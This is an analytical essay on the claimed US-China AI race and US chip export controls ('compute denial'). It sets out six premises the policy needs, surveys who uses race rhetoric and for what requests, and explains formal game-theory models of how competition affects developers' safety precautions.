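# The AI race and compute denial: the argument, its premises and the evidence

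## The race claim, compute denial and the six premises that connect them

Many American officials and technology executives describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. This *race claim* holds that companies or states compete to reach some level of AI first, and that the order in which they arrive matters greatly. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted the advanced chips and chipmaking machines that Chinese organisations can buy. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Compute denial* is a policy of trying to slow a rival's AI development by keeping it from getting or renting advanced AI chips, or the machines to make them.

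The United States is restricting China's access to chips while also negotiating with it over AI. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, filed a rule against *remote access*, in which a Chinese firm rents chips in another country's data centres instead of buying them. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the same day, and they discussed AI safeguards among other subjects. In an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a major achievement that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use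 AI. He also said that US laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Bessent saw no conflict between making such agreements and keeping the lead. Whether there is one depends on what the lead is for, and supporters of the controls give several different answers.

### Chips and the models they train

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its prediction, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. AI chips (graphics processing units, or GPUs, and similar "accelerators") do thousands of these operations at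 once. A single chip would still need centuries to train a frontier model, so developers link tens of thousands of chips and divide the work.

Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 GPUs, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel* by Barath Harithas, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he was then a fellow. The largest American training runs when he wrote used about 100,000, at xAI's site in Memphis, and if the trend holds, a single frontier model could take millions by 2030. Running a finished model also takes chips. Every answer requires further passes through the parameters, and a system that reasons at length or carries out tasks for a user makes a great many passes per request.

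The compute that goes into a training run is a simple product:

$$C = N \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the operations per second each chip can perform, $u$ the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and $t$ the running time. Compute denial limits $N$ and $s$. A developer with a third as many chips of the same kind needs three times as long to complete the same run. It can also reduce the $C$ it needs, either through better algorithms or through *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of someone else's model.

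Few firms can supply these chips. Nvidia, AMD and Intel design them in the United States, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the most advanced ones. Samsung and SK Hynix, in South Korea, make the memory the processors use. All of these manufacturers depend on equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML sells the most precise kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Each of these stages is a possible choke point, because a government that can bind a handful of companies can hope to control what everyone downstream receives.

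China has substitutes for parts of this chain. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, reached the fairly advanced "7 nanometre" generation in 2022 using older lithography machines. CSIS explains that SMIC's engineers did this by splitting each fine pattern into several coarser ones and printing them on top of one another. Design software may be harder to replace, since a newcomer has to build it almost from scratch.

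### Two races under one name

People use "race" for two contests. In one, companies compete for customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another and with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the other, states compete for military and economic power, and the models their companies build count as national assets.

A lead means something different in the race between countries than in the race between companies. Suppose the best American model is nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, and the second-best American company is one month behind the best. The United States then has a nine-month lead, but the leading company has only one month to spare before a competitor overtakes it. Chip controls can lengthen the country's lead but not the company's, because they leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can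 pay for.

The two contests also require different ways of counting chips. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about three times as many AI accelerators as China, and better ones. Harithas argues that the right measure is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, not how many each country has in total. American chips are spread across several rival companies, so a Chinese government willing to pool its country's chips could support one strong competitor with a much smaller total, though this would leave its other developers short of chips.

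### How the policy began

China's State Council published a national plan for AI in 2017. The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. At the commission's summit that July, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, warned of strategic competitors who dominate critical technology supply chains and use that dominance to coerce others (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021).

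Fourteen months later, on 16 September 2022, he gave the speech that became the best-known statement of the policy. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said that the United States had until then used a "sliding scale" in export controls, under which staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was enough. He dropped that standard and said that for foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a ..." Unlike the old standard, the new one sets no lead that counts as enough.

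Sullivan listed AI as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems, and gave biotechnology and clean energy similar weight. He did not mention human-level AI. He said that sanctions over the war in Ukraine had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and that this showed export controls could "over time degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities. This argument is about weapons, and it would hold even if nobody expected AI to match human beings.

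Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, BIS released the first broad controls. They covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making semiconductors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that later tightened the controls. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea among AI safety researchers that AI development is easiest to control through hardware. According to the essay, these researchers first worried that anyone might misuse AI, but around 2021 and 2022 their worry narrowed to China, which might misuse AI and might also reach human-level AI first.

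Compute denial has never been total. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. In November, Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence.

### From wanting to be first to holding a rival back

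Most versions of the race claim name *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as the finishing line. The term means AI at least as capable as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though writers set the bar at different heights. The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum set it high, at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025) they reject the view that states should race, but first they reconstruct it with some care. They find four assumptions behind it:

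1. Developers can build AGI, or something comparably powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase for a lead, technological or otherwise, that is large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The reasoning is that AGI could automate most labour and speed up research, and that economic and technological superiority turns into military superiority.
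3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage. The usual fear is that an authoritarian state would use it to entrench its rule worldwide.
4. Some other actor is already racing, or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that a race needs a definite end state, and the only plausible one they see is a decisive strategic advantage. They note that countries also compete over national income, but there is no "GDP race". Without such an end state, the loser can catch up later, so being second is much less frightening.

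They model the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, using numbers only to rank the outcomes. If neither side races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had. Someone who accepts this picture would try to avoid slowing down at home and to slow the competitor down. Compute denial is a way to slow the competitor without its consent, in an attempt to reach the outcome in which only one side races at full speed.

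The four assumptions explain why a state would want to be first. They don't show that withholding chips will make it first, or that being first will turn out well. Compute denial will do what its supporters want only if six premises hold. The first two restate the core of the racing view, and the other four concern the means.

1. *Prize.* Reaching AGI or a similar level first brings an advantage large and lasting enough that the order of arrival matters greatly. This is false if a country that arrives some months later gets much the same benefits and can still defend itself.
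2. *Rival.* China is after the same prize and, left alone, could win it or come close. It is false if Chinese leaders and developers mainly want something else, such as cheap AI throughout industry, and would go on wanting it with unlimited chips.
3. *Supply.* The United States and its partners can keep a large part of the compute that China would otherwise have out of its reach for as long as it matters. Smuggled, rented and home-made chips that together filled most of the shortfall would refute this.
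4. *Capability.* A developer with much less compute ends up with clearly weaker models, with fewer copies of them at work, or with the same models much later. The evidence against it would be a compute gap that keeps widening while Chinese models stay the same few months behind.
5. *Use of the lead.* American developers and officials spend the time they gain on something that improves the outcome, above all on making AI safe. It fails if they release models as fast as they would have anyway, because they are racing one another.
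6. *Response.* What China and other states do in reaction costs less than the controls gain. It fails if denial builds up a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers, provokes retaliation that hurts more than the delay helps, or turns a half-hearted competitor into a determined one.

These premises are matters of degree. The supply premise can hold without a perfect embargo, and CSIS describes the goal as raising the barrier to entry until improvised clusters can no longer meet it. Harithas argues that China can piece together enough chips to match American training runs in the near term, and that the controls will constrain it later, when a single model takes millions of chips. The effect of denial therefore depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives very soon, the chips already in China may suffice, and if it arrives late, China will have had time to build its own chip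 industry. Denial has the most effect between those dates, and the length of that window depends on how fast training runs grow and how fast Chinese factories improve.

The premises also depend on one another. A strong Chinese response can make the supply premise false after it has held for some years, and controls could make a false rival premise true if they convince Beijing that AGI is a decisive prize. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had long assumed Beijing was running the same race a few steps behind.

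Someone who was 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treated the six as independent, should be only about 26 per cent sure that all of them are true. The calculation shows that an argument can be doubtful as a whole even when each premise is likely, though the premises are not independent and the figure should not be taken as an estimate. A supporter can fairly reply that a one-in-four chance of averting lasting domination by an authoritarian state is worth losing a lot of chip revenue. That reply works only if a failed attempt at denial would do little harm, so it depends heavily on the response premise.

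### Which aims need which premises

Compute denial can be worthwhile even if some of the premises fail, because its supporters have several goals for it. For example, the stated purpose of the November 2026 rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), is to stop certain foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", with no mention of a race.

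| Aim | Premises it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Reach AGI first and keep the advantage | All six | Nothing |
| Give American developers time to make AI safe | Rival, supply, capability, use of the lead, response | A lasting prize, if a hurried rival could do grave harm anyway |
| Limit China's military use of AI | Supply, capability, response | Prize, rival, and any particular use of the lead |
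| Keep defenders ahead of Chinese cyberattacks | Supply, capability, response, and use of the lead in the sense that defenders get the better models | Prize and rival |
| Trade access to chips for an agreement on AI | Supply, capability, and a China that prefers a deal to building its own chips | Prize and use of the lead |

The military aim needs the fewest premises, but it needs a stricter version of one of them, because denial has to stop even small quantities of chips. An army that wants a few thousand chips for targeting or weapons design can probably get them even if a laboratory that wants several hundred thousand cannot. The Cairo Review essay disputes the aim itself, arguing that the companies that build China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no link to the military. That is a reason to doubt that denying chips to DeepSeek always denies them to a weapons programme.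 But an army can adopt a model that civilians built, and can do so freely when the developer publishes the model's parameters.

The safety aim depends most on the fifth premise. American companies are racing each other as well as China, so a longer lead over China gives one of them room to slow down only if its American competitors also slow down, and export controls cannot make them do so.

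## Who describes AI as a race, and what they ask for

People who call AI a race disagree about what the winner gets, so they draw different conclusions about chips, as their reactions to DeepSeek's R1 show. R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, performed about as well as its American competitors and seemed to have needed far less compute. DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip built to reduced specifications so that Nvidia could legally sell it in China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded by arguing for export controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said R1 proved that President Trump was right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. A House of Representatives committee accused Nvidia of skirting the controls. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua claimed that DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that such controls could hold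 back Chinese AI.

*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the US government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed R1 in the months after its release. It describes a cycle in which officials cite a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. The House committee's reasoning fits this description. Controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and the committee took that as grounds for more controls. But a real race would produce much the same talk, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two countries are in one.

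People who describe AI as a race make at least three different claims. One is that the first country to build AGI will gain lasting dominance. Another is that the winner will be the country whose chips, software and standards spread furthest. A third is that domestic rules that slow American companies allow China to overtake them. OpenAI's executives have argued all three at various times.

### A race to AGI

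In April 2026 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, published *When the chips are down* with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Lu sets out much of their material in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The evidence consists of newspaper advertisements, essays by executives, testimony to Congress, company submissions, lobbying websites and press investigations from 2017 onwards. These documents can establish who said what and what they wanted, but they are weaker evidence that the race argument changed anyone's mind, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China.

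In the essay "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI is a decisive strategic technology, that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing infrastructure and energy to stay ahead.

Amodei's essay of the same year, "Machines of Loving Grace", contains a plan for using a lead in AI. He called it an "entente strategy" and credited it to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government. A group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. The allies would then offer authoritarian states a share of AI's economic benefits if they adopted liberal democracy. States that refused would face a coalition with a superior AI-equipped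 military. This plan depends heavily on the prize premise, because the lead has to be big enough to frighten a nuclear power and last through the bargaining.

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* reports that Amodei, arguing for export controls in January 2025, described DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government" with a record of human rights violations and aggression abroad, and said that this government would be far more "unfettered" if it could match the United States in AI. This danger begins when China draws level, so it could justify denying China compute even if arriving first brought no permanent advantage. Amodei has since argued for a slower pace of development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), so his support for controls is no longer part of a case for going as fast as possible.

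In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this as a sign of how much support the idea has gained. The paper argues against such a race, partly because the United States might lose it.

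Aschenbrenner's trillion dollars and the commission's programme would both speed up AI development at home, while Amodei's entente would also slow the other side down. Speeding up and slowing a rival both widen a lead, and supporters often want both. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

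The Biden administration chose to slow China down. Three ideas became popular in Washington: that AGI would come soon, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep a decisive strategic advantage. In January 2025 two Axios journalists wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, and that officials calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. But the first export controls, in October 2022, came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer reports that key officials grew more concerned about AGI only after its release. Fear of losing a race to AGI was probably one motive for the first controls and a stronger one for the later ones. Sullivan's September 2022 speech, which made an argument about weapons, is consistent with that order.

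### A race for customers

Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." On this view, American companies win by selling to as many countries as possible. David Sacks said victory means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". The stack is the chips, the data centres and the models that run in them. Chris Lehane of OpenAI similarly told an Axios event in March 2025 that the winner would build "the AI rails for the world".

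The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". The plan opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. It then says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The size of an ecosystem depends on how many people use it, so this is a contest over adoption, which no country could win with a single model.

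The policy on chips soon changed to match. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says that when the administration asked for comments on its plan in March 2025, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. A few months later, the administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with Biden's rules, but Trump's Commerce Department had blocked it. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump in person, arguing that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it went without them. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology.

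Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, protested in a letter to Lutnick that the sales endangered America's "economic and military edge" in AI. The signatories and the White House both wanted to beat China, but the signatories were concerned with how good each side's models and weapons would be, while Lutnick was concerned with whose products Chinese programmers would build on.

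Wanting the world to use American technology does not by itself require selling chips to China, because the United States could refuse China and sell freely to everyone else. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers in favour of local ones. Clearer rules for those countries would address that complaint without any sales to China. The market-share argument supports Huang's conclusion only if sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips for longer than denial would hold them back, which is a factual question about the Chinese chip industry.

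Some people accept the premise about adoption but reject the conclusion about sales. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that the long-run winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Chan nonetheless recommended export controls, help for building data centres and support for open-source models. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, took a middle position. She agreed with export controls on the most advanced chips but urged the government to let American companies sell the rest of the stack abroad.

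### China as a reason not to regulate

Technology companies used China as an argument against regulation well before anyone restricted AI chips. In 2018 Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has documented the same argument being used against antitrust and data privacy rules.

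In 2024 companies used the race argument to oppose SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the industry backed a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The head of one trade organisation called this moratorium important in the race against China, and advertisements for it warned against letting China get the upper hand.

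OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan makes the widest range of requests. It mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal, from faster construction of data centres to more government use of AI and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. Without these measures, OpenAI wrote, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI" (quoted in The Wire China).

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race against China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". That August Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political action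 committee that can raise unlimited sums for campaigning. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda and to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has started two such committees.

By May 2026 the argument had spread to debates over where to build data centres. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, suggested that Chinese propaganda was behind local opposition to them. Its chief executive wrote that Beijing "cannot out-build us, so it is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves." Capelouto's sources thought it far-fetched that China was driving the opposition in any meaningful way. Samm Sacks, a scholar of US-China technology policy, told him that Chinese state media tend to exploit existing American disputes.

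None of these campaigns depends on a view about chips. A lobbyist who opposes state AI laws can favour either a total embargo on China or selling it everything. The argument against a rule requires only that the rule would noticeably slow American developers and that this would leave America worse off than having no rule. Both conditions depend on the particular rule, so calling AI a race doesn't establish either of them.

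### Does it matter who profits?

*When the chips are down* compares what people said about China with what they stood to gain. For example, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officers in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of government money so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

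Other cases involve military contracts or investments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in the same period. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

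These facts are a good reason to check what such people say, but they don't show that any of it is false. Aschenbrenner's fund is especially weak evidence of bad faith, because someone who sincerely believed his essay would have made the same investments. The account of the 2017 meeting is more damaging, because it describes a specific factual claim that Altman used to ask for money. But it rests on what officials told a magazine about private conversations, and Altman may have believed what he said.

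Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* makes the strongest form of the argument from interest, calling the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular technology. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. That opposition gives the industry a motive to change the subject to China, but it cannot explain why former officials and security experts opposed chip sales that the industry's most valuable company wanted.

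Companies also have opposing commercial interests in export controls. Anthropic supports the controls, which handicap its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, which loses customers because of them, called them "misguided". If a profit motive were enough to discredit a position, it would discredit both the claim that controls work and the claim that they backfire. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, has resisted stronger controls, even though Meta's chief executive praises slowing rivals down.

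The charitable foundation Open Philanthropy has similarly paid for both research that informed the controls and journalism that criticises the thinking behind them. The foundation, which is concerned with global catastrophic risks, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that Lu names as having shaped Biden's policy. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Lu discloses. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

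A speaker's interests are a good reason to check whether the stated reason supports the request. OpenAI's submission asks for new data centres, which follows fairly directly from a wish to stay ahead, because they would plausibly give American developers more compute. Looser copyright rules might help too, but OpenAI would have to show that the extra data would appreciably affect the lead. David Sacks opposed safety rules on the ground that China would not slow down, but he also favoured selling China chips. These positions look inconsistent if he means a race to AGI, but they are compatible if he means a race for customers. Critics who accuse him of hypocrisy first need to establish which race he means.

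Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer and wrote *When the chips are down* with three others, distrusts race rhetoric but still supports compute denial. He argues in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* that losing the lead in model capability would be damaging for the United States and that chips determine who is ahead. He accepts that there are good arguments for selling China chips no better than Huawei's best, but he objects to selling it the most capable ones. He also notes that Huang's advice suits Nvidia's market share.

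### From risky talk to a dangerous fiction

Criticism of race rhetoric goes back to 2018, when Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talking about a race could be harmful in itself, and that both the talk and an actual race carried dangers, including pressure to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious national goals. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* took up their argument in 2019, arguing that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation between research groups less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

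Ó hÉigeartaigh's later paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" makes a stronger claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives a version of the argument in which a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the strong form of the race story comes almost entirely from the West. The existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. The claim is about China's goals, so evidence from China can confirm or refute it regardless of who profits in Washington.

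He also warns that the story could become self-fulfilling by persuading Chinese leaders that AGI is worth racing for. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays on the arms race metaphor share this worry. The warning is plausible, but it makes later evidence harder to interpret. If Beijing did start a crash programme to build AGI, supporters of denial would say that they had been right about China from the start, and critics would say that denial had provoked it. The programme's existence would fit both accounts, so resolving the dispute would require evidence of when Chinese leaders decided to start it and what they were reacting to.

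## How competition can lower safety: the formal models

Critics of race rhetoric fear that competitors will cut corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and precautions slowing them down. How careful the leading team can be depends on the size of its lead and how much its competitors would mind if it won, and compute denial might change both.

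### A lead divided by enmity

In the model, each team has a fixed capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, so more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's $s$ is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a competitor's safe success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is its *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's safe success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would rather have a disaster than see a competitor succeed safely.

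Armstrong and colleagues look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and call the leader's lead over the second-ranked team $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below $s - \Delta$, and overtaking is then worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $(1 - e)s$. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

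$$s - \Delta \le (1 - e)\,s, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so its safety is $\Delta / e$, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. The paper gives this result without the algebra. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same expression as a special case of a more general model, and also derives the second team's safety, which is $1 - e$ times the leader's. When the lead is smaller than the enmity, these safety levels give the two teams equal scores, so the leader would lose first place if it were any more careful.

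The following numbers are invented to show how denial could help and how it could defeat itself.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Denial doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Denial doubles the lead and the enmity | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the first row, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to overtake, and overtaking would then be worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. In the last row, denial has not made the leader any safer. In general, denial makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

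Enmity in this formula measures how bad the laggard thinks it would be for the leader to win. If an American developer leads, enmity depends on how Chinese leaders view an American victory, and that depends partly on what the United States plans to do with its lead. Amodei's "entente" plan could lower enmity by offering to share benefits, but its military threat could raise it. Whether export controls themselves make China more hostile is an empirical question. Someone who believes that Chinese leaders already see an American victory as a catastrophe should expect denial to help in this model, because enmity would already be at its maximum of 1 and export controls could not raise it.

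Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging projects. Sharing technology is roughly the opposite of denial. Their formula gives no reason to prefer sharing to denial, since a wider lead and lower enmity have the same effect on safety. But sharing could lower enmity and shrink the lead at once, and the net effect would depend on which changed more.

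### More competitors and better information

To find the average danger over many possible races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more relative to cutting corners, and this always makes the race safer. They then vary how much the teams know. With an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

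| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous because they narrow the gap between the top two teams. When every team's capability is known, that gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

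Knowledge is harmful in these examples because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. If two teams learn that they are nearly level, each knows that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. But when enmity is lower, knowing more can make disaster less likely. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if they also know the other team's.

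Emery-Xu and colleagues show that much also depends on luck. In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, while in theirs a higher score only improves a state's chances. They call the strength of this effect *decisiveness*, $m$. If state $i$ has score $k_i$ and its rival has score $k_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}},$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 60 per cent of the time if $m$ is 2, and 98 per cent of the time if $m$ is 20. In an indecisive race, cutting corners buys only a slightly better chance of winning, so states stay careful. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous.

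Knowing a rival's capability also becomes less harmful when luck matters more. In one set of simulations with high enmity, states that knew each other's capabilities ran a higher risk than states that knew only their own when $m$ was above about 6, and a lower risk when it was below. Export controls give a developer that relies on smuggled or rented chips good reason to hide how much compute it has. That secrecy would raise the risk in a race that luck could decide, but might lower it if the slightest lead were enough to win.

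The paper illustrates the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own missiles. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state overreacting because it wrongly thought it was behind, but it shows faster production more than reduced safety. The paper also presents its cases as illustrations of the model rather than as tests of it.

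The model also covers races in which the loser's experiments, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, since each bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. This assumption may be more realistic for AI, because a Chinese developer that came second would still run its own models, and a safe American victory would not remove the danger from them.

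### When a laggard gambles

In both of these models, each state chooses its level of safety once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states decide repeatedly whether to deploy a new technology or wait. Each state can reach three levels of knowledge, and at the highest it can deploy the technology without risk. Before then, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. If it waits, it can learn more, but its rival may win first.

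A wider lead does not always make this race safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A laggard that is both hostile and capable uses it while behind, because that is its best chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better, so it becomes more cautious. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is behind but still close enough to win by cutting the corner. A runner much further back gives up, and one level with the leader has more to lose from getting caught.

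This is a serious problem for a policy of partial denial. If hostility is high and controls leave China somewhat behind, but with models still good enough for a risky military or economic bid, the race could be more dangerous than a close one. The laggard can get lucky with an inferior technology before the leader has finished, and the leader may take more risks to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Controls that left China with no realistic chance would make the race safer, and helping it draw level might too. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, any increase in the lead helps as long as enmity stays the same, because the leader can choose a safety level that makes overtaking not worth the risk.

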